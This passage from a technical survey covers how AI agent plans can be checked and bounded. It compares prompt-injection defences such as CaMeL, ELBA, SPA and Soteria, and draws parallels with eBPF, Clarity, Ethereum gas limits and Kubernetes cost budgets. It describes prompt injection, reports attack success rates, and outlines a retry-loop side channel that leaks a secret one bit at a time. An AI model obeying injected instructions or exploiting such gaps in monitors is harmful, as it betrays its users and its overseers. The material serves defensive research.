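Zhou and colleagues compare ELBA with CaMeL, an earlier defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. In CaMeL, one model writes the whole program before seeing any untrusted data. A second model reads the data but can't call tools. Hidden instructions therefore can't change which steps the program contains, but the program also can't adapt to the data.

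The comparison uses 21 tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, from the benchmark AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks each system completed without any attack, with its security policies on and off:

| Model | ELBA, on | CaMeL, on | ELBA, off | CaMeL, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

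ELBA completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but the differences with policies off are small enough to be chance. Under attack, each model had 105 attempts per type of attack, of which ELBA completed 40 to 52 and CaMeL 22 to 30. ELBA used a new kind of policy that CaMeL didn't, so the policies may explain as much of the gap as recursive agents do.

None of these attacks succeeded against either system, even with policies off, because the models didn't follow the hidden instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test of ELBA, in which any agent that read an attacker's text was given that text as its task. All 735 attacks on each model failed with policies on, but between 114 and 310 succeeded with policies off, depending on the model.

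Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a similar drop on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning on the policies halved CaMeL's performance. They also found that CaMeL's security checks don't cover the ordinary retry loop that runs outside the program. An attacker can learn only one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocks an attempt, but the loop lets the attacker repeat this until the whole secret is out.

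ELBA's flexibility makes it slower than CaMeL. Its total run time on AgentDojo was about three times as long, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading data.

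## What can be proved about a plan without knowing what its tools do?

A checker can prove a good deal about which calls a plan makes, in what order, and where their arguments come from, but very little about what those calls return or change. From the text of the order plan, it can prove that every run calls `status` only after `find_order` and passes it whatever `find_order` returned, and that the plan returns "refund" only if `status` has returned "lost". It can't determine from the text whether order A17 belongs to Ada, whether the parcel is lost, or whether a call to `status` changes anything.

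Leaving the tools unspecified even makes some questions easier. The earlier plan calls `run` and then calls `delete_file` if the answer is "go". By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide in general whether the actual interpreter ever gives that answer. But a checker can determine whether the plan would delete a file with *some* tool in place of `run`. Because some tool returns "go", the checker warns that the plan may delete a file, which is a false alarm if p never outputs "go". But if no possible tool leads to a deletion, the plan won't delete a file with the actual interpreter either.

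*Agentproof* (2026) studies questions of this kind for agent programs from four frameworks. It turns each program into a graph of steps and possible transitions, and each rule into a small finite-state controller that tracks the calls. For the rule "a person must approve before any deletion", the controller needs three states: not approved, approved and violated. A checker can explore every reachable combination of a step and a state. With this rule, a graph of 5,000 steps has at most 15,000 combinations, however often its loops repeat, and Agentproof took less than a second on graphs of that size. Among 18 workflows, it commonly found dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human approvals.

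A check like this treats every transition as possible, so it may report a violation on a path that no run can take. To rule out such paths, the checker has to analyze the tests along them.

### Calls as unknown functions

An *uninterpreted call* is a call about which an analysis assumes only that equal arguments give equal answers. Suppose a tool `forward` takes an email address and returns the address to which its mail is forwarded. This plan follows five forwards from x:

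```
a := call forward(x)
b := call forward(a)
c := call forward(b)
d := call forward(c)
e := call forward(d)
if c = x then {
  if e = x then {
    if a = x then { return "forwards to itself" }
    else {
      r := call delete_account(x)
      return "deleted"
    }
  }
  else { return "no change" }
}
else { return "no change" }
```

Can it ever delete an account? Write t₀ for x and t₁ to t₅ for the five answers, so that each term is `forward` of the one before. The path to `delete_account` requires t₃ = t₀, t₅ = t₀ and t₁ ≠ t₀. *Congruence closure* is a procedure that derives every equality that follows from the given ones, using the rule that equal arguments give equal answers:

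1. Since t₃ = t₀, `forward` gives the same answer for both, so t₄ = t₁.
2. Since t₄ = t₁, in the same way t₅ = t₂.
3. Since t₅ = t₀ as well, t₂ = t₀.
4. Applying `forward` to both sides gives t₃ = t₁.
5. Since t₃ = t₀, it follows that t₁ = t₀.

This contradicts t₁ ≠ t₀, so the plan never deletes an account, whatever function `forward` computes.

Now remove the test `e = x`. The procedure stops after the second step with three groups of equal terms: t₀ and t₃, t₁ and t₄, t₂ and t₅. Nothing contradicts t₁ ≠ t₀, and the groups describe a case in which the deletion happens, namely three addresses that forward to one another in a ring. Mathur, Madhusudan and Viswanathan (2018), in *Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs*, state the general rule. Some choice of tools makes a run follow a given path if and only if congruence closure never equates two terms that a test on the path found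 to be different. (For plans with constants, we also add that different constants are unequal, such as "yes" and "no".)

A loop-free plan has finitely many paths, each with finitely many terms, so a checker can decide whether any given line is reachable. It can also decide whether two loop-free plans always return the same result, by checking whether any pair of their paths can occur on the same input and return different results. For example, a plan that calls `status(o)` twice and returns the second answer is equivalent to one that calls it once. Thirty branches in a row give more than a billion paths, so in practice people use *SMT solvers*, programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, usually without trying the paths one by one.

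If a tool hangs, a proof that a plan never makes a particular call still holds, because the interrupted run has made only calls that a completed run would also have made. A proof that two plans are equivalent may fail, because one plan may call the tool that hangs while the other never does.

The method still gives false alarms when it lacks a relevant fact about a tool. Suppose `lower` converts text to lower case, and a plan applies it to x, applies it again to the result, and deletes a file if the two results differ. The file is never deleted, but the analysis can't prove this without the axiom lower(lower(x)) = lower(x). *What's Decidable About Program Verification Modulo Axioms?* (2019) studies how adding axioms affects what a checker can decide.

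### Giving the checker a tool's state

With a stateful tool, the method can approve a plan that it should reject:

```
a := call next()
b := call next()
if a = b then { return "kept" }
else {
  r := call delete_file(x)
  return "deleted"
}
```

The two calls to `next` have the same arguments, so the analysis concludes that a = b and that the plan never deletes a file. But if `next` is a counter, the calls return different values and every run deletes a file.

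The fix is to pass the state as an extra argument. We can then describe the tool with two ordinary functions, `ans` for its answer and `new` for its next state. If w₀ is the state before the first call, the plan computes

a = ans(w₀),  w₁ = new(w₀)
b = ans(w₁),  w₂ = new(w₁)

Now a = b would follow from w₀ = w₁, but nothing implies that the two states are equal, so the checker correctly reports that the plan may delete a file. These formulas still contain only equalities and function symbols, so the problem remains decidable for loop-free plans.

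The fix makes some true facts harder to prove. If all tools share one state, the checker can't prove that two calls to `status` give the same answer when an email is sent between them, even if the email has nothing to do with parcels. Someone can restore such proofs by declaring that `send_email` and `status` have separate states, or that a tool only reads and so leaves the state unchanged, but the proof is wrong if the declaration is wrong. When outside events can change the state at any time, each call needs a new, unknown state, and equal arguments no longer imply anything about the answers. Random tools need the same treatment, with the random choice as the extra argument.

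### Loops and recursive calls

A loop with a constant count, such as `repeat 20 times`, causes no new difficulty, because we can write its body out 20 times. If the count comes from an input or a tool, a run can nest calls to any depth, so no finite list of terms covers every run. Mathur and colleagues prove that verification is undecidable for programs with ordinary while-loops and uninterpreted calls.

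The problem is also undecidable for bounded-loop plans with unknown counts. We can turn any program with while-loops into such a plan by replacing each while-loop with a bounded loop of n rounds, where n is a new input. The new loop does nothing once the old loop's condition fails, and the plan aborts if the condition still holds after n rounds. Every terminating run of the original program is then a run of the plan for some large enough n. A checker that covered all values of n would therefore solve the problem for while-loops.

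Mathur and colleagues found a class of programs with loops, called *coherent programs*, for which the problem is decidable. Every path through a coherent program meets two conditions:

- When the program computes a value that it has computed before, some variable still holds that value.
- When a test finds that x = y, every value that the program has computed from x or y is still in some variable.

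For example, a program breaks the second condition if it sets z to f(x), then sets z to f(z), and then passes a test that x = y. At that point f(x) must equal f(y), but no variable holds f(x) any more.

The next program breaks the first condition. A tool `next` returns the page after a given page, and the program looks for the page two before page z by keeping y two pages ahead of x:

```
y := call next(x)
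y := call next(y)
while y and z differ {
  x := call next(x)
  y := call next(y)
}
```

When x first moves, the program recomputes a page that y held after the first line and lost in the second. The program becomes coherent if we add a variable g that always holds the page between x and y, even though nothing reads g. For any number k, a checker can decide whether k such *ghost variables* are enough, add them, and verify the program. Here it can prove that if the loop ends, z is the page two after x.

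Under these conditions, a checker following a path needs to record only which variables are equal, which must differ, and which hold the result of a call on which others. A fixed set of variables allows only finitely many such records, so a finite-state controller can check paths of any length. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the checker's memory grows at most polynomially with the program's length, though its running time may grow exponentially. Mathur and colleagues also show that a checker can decide whether a program is coherent, and that verification becomes undecidable again if either condition is dropped.

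These results extend to recursive programs, which are programs that call themselves. Verification is decidable for coherent recursive programs, but it is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

If the variables can hold only finitely many values, verification is decidable with or without recursion, and coherence isn't needed. For example, suppose a recursive plan has three yes/no variables. It can start in 8 states and end in 8 states, so there are 64 possible pairs of start and end states. The checker begins with an empty table and goes through the plan's text repeatedly, looking up each recursive call in the table and adding every new pair it finds. It stops when a pass adds nothing, which takes at most 65 passes. The table then contains every possible outcome, however deeply the calls nest.

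If a start has no pair in the finished table, no run from that start returns. The cycle in which `answer` calls `helper` and `helper` runs `answer` leaves the table empty. The plan that used `run_plan` to search for the smallest suitable n has no finite table, because n can grow without limit. A common workaround, *predicate abstraction*, replaces such values with a few yes/no facts, such as whether n is above 100, but produces more false alarms.

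### Following the data

*SPA* avoids the difficulty with loops by tracking only where data comes from. Each step in its plan language does one of six things: call a tool, branch, loop over a collection, retrieve a stored result, send the user a message, or query an isolated language model that has no tools. Arguments can be constants, variables, parts of variables, or lists and records made from these. The language has no arithmetic, text templates or user-defined functions, and a condition can apply only one of eight fixed tests, such as "equals" or "less than". The text of each step therefore shows which earlier results it uses.

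The checker gives every value two labels, one for how confidential it is and one for how trustworthy. A tool's output is at least as confidential as its most confidential input, and no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy one. The people who deploy the system also declare labels for each tool's output and limits on what the tool may receive. Suppose a plan reads an invoice from an email and pays the account named in it. If `read_email` returns untrusted data and `pay` requires trusted data, SPA rejects the plan before any tool runs.

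Steps inside a branch inherit the labels of its condition, so untrusted data can't determine whether a payment happens either. The checker treats both branches as possible and checks a loop's body only once. One pass is enough because variables set in the body are discarded after each iteration.

In tests with a strong prompt-injection attack, no attack succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, and 0.2 percent succeeded on an extension in which agents reuse results from earlier requests. But when there was no attack, turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the extension. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice, require an action that depends on outside data. The label shows that the account number came from an email, but not whether it is the right account.

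Even the origin of data depends partly on what tools do. Suppose `save_note` stores a secret and `load_note` later returns it. No variable in the plan connects the two calls, so only the label declared for `load_note` can mark its result as secret. If that label is "public", SPA may approve a plan that sends the secret to a stranger.

Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, also plan without knowing tool outputs, by tracking which inputs are available but not their values. A user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner finds a valid five-step plan with one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. Each forecast needs a latitude, and one lookup makes a latitude available, but the planner doesn't record which city it belongs to. The real task takes seven calls, because Nice and Tuesday need their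 own lookups. A language model proposes the missing calls during execution, and an ordinary program accepts them only if the rest of the plan stays valid. That program can't check whether a forecast is for the right city, so a second model judges each result afterwards and can make mistakes.

### Assuming a property and checking it later

A checker needs assumptions about a tool's answers to prove facts that depend on them. A tool's *contract* is its declared precondition and postcondition. The checker proves that every call meets the tool's precondition and assumes the postcondition in the rest of the proof. When the plan runs, the runner tests each answer against the postcondition and stops the plan if the test fails.

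The proof then covers every run until the run ends or a contract fails. A badly behaved tool can prevent the plan from finishing, but it can't make the plan continue past a broken assumption that the run-time test detects.

Contracts can also cover language models. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each model step a precondition and a postcondition, and explicitly assumes that when the precondition holds, the step can produce a result that meets the postcondition. *Soteria* has a similar step. For example, a model might select flights under a contract that requires at least one flight and enough seats on each. If the answer violates the contract, Soteria retries a limited number of times and halts if every attempt fails.

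One of Soteria's examples is a request to cancel an airline reservation. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and only after a check that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. A plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if there are at most 24. As Soteria works through the plan, it builds a formula for what is known at each point by adding the postcondition of each call and the condition of each branch. It also keeps a symbolic log of the calls, with their order, arguments and answers. At every point where the plan can end, the program verifier Dafny must prove that each cancellation in the log comes after a check of the same reservation that returned "true". The plan never makes this check, so Soteria rejects it before any tool runs.

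The rule refers to what the check returned. If the tool wrongly returns "true" for a flight that has already left, the plan satisfies the rule but cancels a reservation it shouldn't.

A run-time test can't check everything that a proof leaves out. Soteria's contracts cover only a call's inputs and outputs, so a payment tool that returns a valid confirmation but charges the card twice passes the test. The test also runs after the tool has acted. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, but if the run stops because the write broke its contract, the agent never reads the file back. Soteria also rejects plans with cycles, because its method needs to process the steps in a fixed order.

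On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria had no policy violations, while no rival system avoided violations on more than 93 percent of tasks in any test. It usually completed more tasks too. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 88 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 56 percent for the best rival. But most of the improvement in compliance came from a monitor that checks each call against the policy just before it runs. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks without a violation as the researchers added parts of the system:

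| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74 | 54 |
| Verification added | 80 | 56 |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 80 | 58 |
| Run-time monitor added | 100 | 100 |

Verification alone did so little partly because Soteria gives the plan to a language model as guidance, and the model may depart from it. Some plans also remained only partly verified. Soteria's strict mode permits only the calls in a fully verified plan, which removes the need for the monitor but also blocks harmless extra requests.

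The monitor enforces the same written rules that the researchers used to count violations, so it should score 100 percent if it works. The researchers wrote these rules with the help of a language model, checked them by hand, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results. The score doesn't cover any rule they missed.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that static analysis works only on finite workflows specified in advance, whereas most realistic agents decide what to do as results arrive. Soteria handles conversations by writing and checking a new plan at every turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 this way, compared with $0.32 without safeguards.

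### Plans that come with proofs

In his talk *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust* (30 June 2026), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposed that an agent should have to prove its plan safe before acting. According to AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a language model writes a plan as a program that other software can inspect, together with a proof that the plan follows a policy. A trusted checker must verify the proof before a separate interpreter carries out the plan. The idea comes from *proof-carrying code*, which researchers developed in the 1990s. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects faulty proofs from any source.

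The write-up includes a small example in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Plans in the example can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. The policy forbids deletion. To prove that a plan that reads a file complies, the model must prove that the rest of the plan is safe for every string the file might contain, which amounts to checking every branch of the request-response tree. The language can express a plan that deletes a file, but no proof exists that such a plan complies. The guarantee still depends on the interpreter, which could delete files whenever a plan requests a read.

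Policies about results are harder to get right. In the 2025 article *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer considers a request to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. A model might write a plan that calls `delete_file("*.txt")`, which removes every text file. If the contract requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, this plan provably fulfils it.

The task's contract lacks a *frame condition*, a statement of what must stay the same. It should require all other files to remain, and then the plan fails verification. The contract for `delete_file` also needs a frame condition, guaranteeing that files that don't match the pattern remain. Without it, a checker couldn't approve even a plan that deletes the two files one by one, because the contract would allow `delete_file("foo.txt")` to delete everything.

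Meijer doesn't expect proofs to cover everything, and compares the remaining run-time checks to those Java makes whenever a program looks up an item in an array. In another talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer proposed checking plans against business rules automatically, with SMT solvers and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". These are design proposals, and according to the 2025 article, nobody has formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's performance, although Meijer expects it to help.

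### When part of the plan is somewhere else

All of these methods need the whole plan, but its parts are often in different places. Liu ran a checker based on λ_A on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub. Such a file typically names a model, its instructions, its tools and a limit on the number of rounds. The checker found that 786 of the files (94.1 percent) were incomplete on their own.

Most of these agents probably work. More than half of the files were for CrewAI, a framework whose users declare tools in Python code, so the checker could not find them in the configuration. The most common finding, in 483 files, was that no tool ended the agent's loop. Liu later found that 300 of these relied on the framework to stop the loop and 95 limited the number of rounds. The other 88 had no visible way to stop, which Liu considers a real risk.

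Liu examined 50 warnings by hand, leaving out CrewAI, to see how many were correct. The setting was missing in 27 cases. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable (a value stored on the computer that runs the program) supplied it. The checker's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 54 percent. An extended checker that also read the Python code withdrew 22 of the 23 false warnings, which raised precision to 27 out of 28, or 96 percent. On a larger sample of 175 warnings, the extended checker raised precision from 51 to 100 percent but also withdrew one of the 90 correct warnings.

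The checker found all 42 faults that Liu planted in complete, working configurations and raised no false alarms on the originals. Its errors on real projects came from reading only part of each plan, not from its rules. A checker can treat a tool as an unknown function if it can find where the plan calls the tool and with which arguments. In many of these projects, the configuration file doesn't even show which tools the agent has or when its loop ends. Reading the code fills most of the gaps, but an environment variable may have one value on the machine where the check runs and another where the agent runs.

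## How do working systems limit what external calls can do?

Programmers used restricted languages that call outside code long before AI agents existed. Linux runs small programs from its users inside the operating system, blockchains run contracts written by strangers, and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, evaluates rules that its users write. Each has its own way to stop a program from running too long or doing damage:

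| System | What the language forbids | Outside calls it allows | Guarantee claimed | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF (Linux) | Unsafe memory access, loops with no provable end | Helper functions in the kernel | Memory safety and termination | A verifier that checks the program before it runs |
| Clarity (Stacks blockchain) | Recursion, unbounded loops | Other Clarity contracts | Cost known before execution | The language's rules and a static analysis |
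| Ethereum contracts | Neither loops nor recursion | Any other contract, including the caller | Computation stays within a prepaid amount | A counter at run time |
| Common Expression Language (Kubernetes) | Recursion, and loops other than passes over a list | Functions built into the host program | Evaluation stays within a budget | A counter at run time, sometimes with an estimate beforehand |

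### eBPF and its trusted helpers

eBPF lets people extend the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without changing the kernel's own code. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a verifier examines each program when someone loads it. *Keel* (2026) lists what the verifier checks: the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow, and terminates on all inputs. To do this, the verifier follows the program's possible paths without running it. That takes time, so the verifier also limits the program's size. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) gives the limit as one million instructions and describes two ways around it. A program can hand over to another program, or it can call `bpf_loop`, which can repeat a piece of code a million times.

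`bpf_loop` is a *helper*, a kernel function that eBPF programs can call. Helpers are eBPF's equivalent of tools. The verifier checks whether a program may call a particular helper, but it doesn't check the helper's code.

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, argue that this undoes much of what verification achieves. They counted 249 helpers in one version of Linux. Some are trivial, but about a third call 500 or more other kernel functions, and the most complex has 4,845 functions in its call graph. Developers were adding roughly 50 helpers every two years, often because the verifier would have rejected the same logic written in eBPF. Among the security-related bug fixes of 2021 and 2022, they found 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers, so even a perfect verifier would have left nearly half of those bugs in place.

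They also wrote programs that passed the verifier and then violated the guarantees it is supposed to enforce. One crashed the kernel by passing a helper an argument that the verifier had not checked closely enough, which triggered a bug in the helper. Another ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that kernel code should hold only briefly.

The long-running program nested bounded loops inside other bounded loops. The repetition happened in a helper, so the verifier's limit on instructions didn't prevent it. Jia and colleagues calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years. If each loop makes a million rounds and the machine completes a billion rounds per second, three nested loops take about 32 years and four take about 32 million years. The guarantee of termination still holds, because every loop is bounded.

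Jia and colleagues propose writing kernel extensions in the safe part of the programming language Rust. A trusted compiler outside the kernel would check each extension and sign it, and the kernel would check only the signature. Rust doesn't rule out endless loops, so a timer would stop any extension that runs too long.

Stopping a program halfway is hard because it may hold locks or other resources that it was going to release later. Rust normally cleans up by running code attached to each object. In the kernel, this cleanup might fail, might need memory that isn't available, or might run untrusted code from the extension's author. Any runner that stops plans in the middle has a similar problem, for instance when a plan has reserved a seat but not yet paid for it.

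The verifier often rejects safe programs because it tracks only approximate facts about each value, a problem on which researchers have made progress since 2023. One remedy is proof-carrying code, in which the program comes with proofs of the facts that the verifier couldn't establish. But the proof checker must be correct too. *Keel*, published in November 2026, reports 13 previously unknown bugs in an earlier checker of this kind, some of which could have let unsafe programs through. It replaces that checker with one formally verified in Lean.

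None of this makes the helpers safer. Huang, Payer and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, still describe helpers as trusted kernel functions that undergo no validation. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) similarly concludes that many practical risks in the running system come from how programs interact with helpers and other parts of the kernel, not from errors in the verifier's reasoning.

Helpers can also connect programs that the verifier has checked only separately. *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting* (Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams, 2024) points out that the verifier's guarantees may therefore fail when several programs interact through helpers. For example, two programs may each fit on the kernel stack, a small area of memory where running functions keep their working data, but overflow it when one runs inside the other. The same problem arises with `answer`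 and `helper`, where the cycle can't be seen in any single text.

### Clarity's closed world

Clarity is a restricted language for *smart contracts*, which are programs that a blockchain stores and runs. A Clarity contract can call other contracts only if they are also written in Clarity, so a guarantee that holds for every Clarity contract can extend across calls. This avoids the problem with eBPF, where a guarantee about programs doesn't cover the helpers they call.

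*Understanding Clarity's Decidability*, from the Stacks blockchain's documentation, describes how the Clarity language rules out recursion and unbounded loops. A program can step through a list, but the programmer must declare the list's maximum length. A *map*, which stores values under keys, needs no maximum size, but a program can't step through it. Stacks concludes that an analysis can cover the complete call graph and accurately estimate a call's cost before it runs, so no call can run out of money partway through.

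The documentation contrasts this with GovernMental, an Ethereum contract that had to clear a table before it could pay out. The table grew until clearing it took more computation than the network allowed in one block, the batch of transactions a blockchain processes together, and the payout got stuck. The programmer couldn't have written a loop to clear the table this way in Clarity. Stacks recommends letting each user handle their own entry instead, which turns one operation of unknown size into many small ones.

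Clarity also forbids *reentrancy*, which means calling back into a contract that hasn't finished its current call. Suppose a contract sends a customer's money before recording that the balance is zero. Without this rule, a recipient that is also a contract could call back during the payment and withdraw the same balance again.

In an ordinary call, a contract can name only contracts that already exist, so every such call leads from a newer contract to an older one, and the graph of these calls has no cycles. Clarity contracts can also accept another contract as an argument, if it implements a declared interface called a *trait*. The calling contract's text then determines which functions the other contract must offer, but not which code will run, so a full analysis has to wait until a transaction supplies the argument.

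The bound may also be far above the actual resource use. An analysis that uses only the declared maximum must treat a list with a maximum of 1,000 entries as full, even if it usually holds three.

Stacks goes too far in suggesting that decidability lets developers predict a contract's behaviour with certainty for any input. The restrictions bound what one call does, but contracts keep data between calls, so a long series of transactions can continue a computation that no single transaction could finish, as with the scripts that carry out Rule 110. The absence of unbounded loops does ease the problem of having too many paths to check, as Stacks says, but doesn't remove it.

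### Ethereum pays for every step

Ethereum's contracts can loop, call themselves, and call contracts that call them back. No checker can decide for every such contract whether it will finish, so the network charges for each operation in units called *gas*. Each transaction has a fixed gas limit. If a call runs out of gas, it stops and the network undoes its changes.

A contract that calls another gives it part of the remaining gas, so the budget is divided in a way that also works for recursive tools. The guarantee covers any program, but it is weaker than Clarity's because gas ensures only that a contract stops. The contract may stop before it finishes its work, as happened with GovernMental.

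Ethereum also limits how deeply calls can nest. The limit was originally fixed at 1,024 levels, which attackers could exploit. Ethereum's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* describes how a malicious contract could call itself 1,023 times and then call its victim. The victim would have no levels left, so its own calls would fail even if it had plenty of gas. A program that was correct on its own could therefore misbehave when called from too deep in a chain of calls.

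Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, introduced a softer limit. (An EIP is a proposal for changing Ethereum, and Vitalik Buterin is one of its founders.) A call may pass on "all but one 64th" of the remaining gas. If N units are left after the caller has paid for the call itself, the called contract gets at most

N − ⌊N/64⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A caller with 1,000,000 units left can pass on 984,375 and keeps 15,625. So if the called contract uses up everything, the caller still has some gas with which to handle the failure. This builds in the reserve that an agent dividing its budget among helpers can easily forget to keep.

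The same proposal raised the gas needed to make a call from 40 to 700 units. Many existing contracts calculated how much gas to pass on by subtracting 40 from what they had. After the change, they would have tried to pass on more than they had left, which the old rules treated as an error. Buterin's rule instead reduces the amount to the permitted maximum, so the old contracts kept working.

### How deep can the calls go?

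The fraction alone puts a limit on depth, because each level has less gas than the one above. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, set the maximum for a single transaction at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 gas. The cheapest possible call costs 114 gas by Ethereum's reckoning, 100 for the call and 14 for preparing its arguments. (Access to a contract that the transaction has already used is cheaper now than in 2016.) Suppose that every contract does nothing except call the next one. If g is the gas at one level, the next level gets

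(63/64) × (g − 114)

Ignoring rounding and the fixed charge for each transaction, a chain that starts with G units has this much left at depth d:

(G + 7,182) × (63/64)^d − 7,182

The number 7,182 is 63 × 114 and accounts for the price of all the calls so far. For the largest permitted transaction, this gives:

| Depth | Gas left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,777,216 |
| 100 | about 3,470,000 |
| 200 | about 712,000 |
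| 300 | about 142,000 |
| 400 | about 23,700 |
| 491 | about 176 |

At depth 491, the contract has enough gas for one more call, but the contract it calls gets only about 61 units and can't make another. The limit of 1,024 levels still exists in the code, but no chain of calls can reach it. Real contracts do more than call each other, so their chains end sooner. For 30 million gas, once the maximum for a whole block, the same calculation gives 528 levels, which matches Ethereum's published figure.

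Because the gas shrinks by a constant factor, the depth grows only with the logarithm of the budget, but this growth still matters for very large budgets. MegaETH, a related blockchain designed for blocks of up to 10 billion gas, found that the 63/64 rule again left enough gas at great depth for the old attack. It instead lets a call pass on only 98/100 of the remaining gas. If each call uses 114 gas, a budget of 10 billion would allow about 900 levels under the 63/64 rule and about 710 under the 98/100 rule. Anyone who copies a forwarding fraction into an agent system should therefore recalculate the depth for their own budget and the amount each call uses.

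A pending upgrade will change what the 63/64 rule applies to. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) proposes charging separately for new data that the network has to store permanently. The amount stored each day had roughly tripled after the block limit rose from 30 to 60 million gas. Under the proposal, a transaction can have two supplies of gas. Ordinary computation uses the first, which is still subject to both the cap of 16,777,216 gas and the 63/64 rule. New storage uses the second, called the *reservoir*, and draws on the first only when the reservoir is empty.

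While a call runs, the called contract has the whole reservoir and can use it up. If it does, the caller must use ordinary gas for new storage. The limit on call depth still holds, because making a call still uses ordinary gas.

The upgrade, called Glamsterdam, has been active on the test network Sepolia since October 6, 2026. Its activation on a second test network, Hoodi, was planned for October 26 but then postponed, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers have since chosen December 15 for Hoodi but have not set a date for the main network.

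### Kubernetes puts a price on each function

The Common Expression Language, or CEL, is more restricted than the other three. A CEL program is a single expression, such as

```
self.minReplicas <= self.replicas && self.replicas <= self.maxReplicas
```

This rule checks that the number of running copies of a program is within a permitted range. Kubernetes evaluates such rules in its API server, the central component that accepts or rejects changes, so a slow rule could delay everyone who uses the system.

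CEL isn't Turing-complete, but Kubernetes also adds up *cost units* as it evaluates an expression. Comparing two numbers adds 1 unit, and writing out a list has a base cost of 40. Unlike running time, cost units don't depend on the hardware or server load, so the same expression with the same input always uses the same number of units.

The Kubernetes source code limits each evaluation of an expression to 1,000,000 units, roughly a tenth of a second. All the evaluations for one policy or object also share a limit of 10,000,000 units, roughly a second. Kubernetes halts any expression that exceeds its limit and reports an error. For some kinds of rules, Kubernetes also estimates the worst case when someone submits the rule, and refuses to store it if the estimate is too high. The rule's author then learns about the problem immediately, not when an unusually large input arrives.

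The work done by functions written outside CEL is harder to measure, because the interpreter can't count the steps inside them. Kubernetes estimates it with a formula for each function. For a text-pattern search, the estimate is about the length of the pattern times the length of the text. A pattern of 20 characters and a text of 10,000 come to 200,000 units, a fifth of what one expression may use. Each formula serves as the function c(n) from the cost bounds for plans, but someone has to supply it by hand.

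In Google's implementation of CEL, the programmer who adds functions supplies their cost estimates through a separate component. As specified in *runtimecost.go*, the component takes a function and its arguments and returns an estimated cost, or nothing if it has no estimate. CEL has reasonable estimates for its standard functions, but it has no information about what an added function does.

A bug report by the Kubernetes developer cici37 (2024) concerns *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, a feature that lets administrators write rules about which changes to accept. These rules may call a function that checks whether a user has permission to do something. Its developers meant each check to count as 350,000 units, so that an expression could make at most two checks and a whole policy at most 28. But nobody had connected the feature to the component that assigns these values, so each check counted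 as the default 1 unit.

The interpreter still counted units and the budgets were still in force, but they no longer limited anything important. If nothing else had counted against the budget, one expression could have made a million checks. At the intended 350,000 units each, those checks would have used 350 billion units, which is nearly ten hours of work at the rate the budgets assume. The limit was meant to be a tenth of a second.

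The tests missed the mistake because they connected the price component themselves, so they tested a setup the running feature didn't use. Another developer, Ben Luddy, exposed it with a test in which the policy passed despite 29 permission checks, one more than the budget should have allowed.

Correcting how much a call counted against the budget was awkward because people already depended on the feature. An expression that had always worked might now exceed its budget, and it was hard to tell which ones would, since the amount used depends on the object being examined. The developers discussed applying the corrected count only to new policies, or letting administrators temporarily keep the old one. Kubernetes later added a switch for strict counting and turned it on by default.

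Even an accurate measure of a function's work doesn't limit the function while it runs. The code quoted in the report passes the function's result to the component that computes this measure, so the interpreter can count a call against the budget only after the call has returned. The last call may therefore exceed the budget, and the budget doesn't stop a call that hangs. Luddy also noted that Kubernetes checks a policy's shared budget only between expressions, so without a working limit on each expression, a single one could far exceed that budget.

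### Limits in AI agent products

In most AI agents, ordinary software, the *runtime*, carries out the tool calls that the model chooses. If the runtime enforces a limit, the limit holds whatever the model writes. If the limit is only part of the model's instructions, it holds as long as the model follows them. Products use both kinds. Their makers change the settings often, and those in the table date from 2025:

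| Product | Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | 10 turns per run, unless the developer changes it | Runtime |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | A maximum number of turns and a maximum cost in dollars, if the developer sets them | Runtime |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | A subagent can't start further subagents | Runtime |
| Anthropic's Research feature | Suggested numbers of subagents and tool calls | Instructions to the model |

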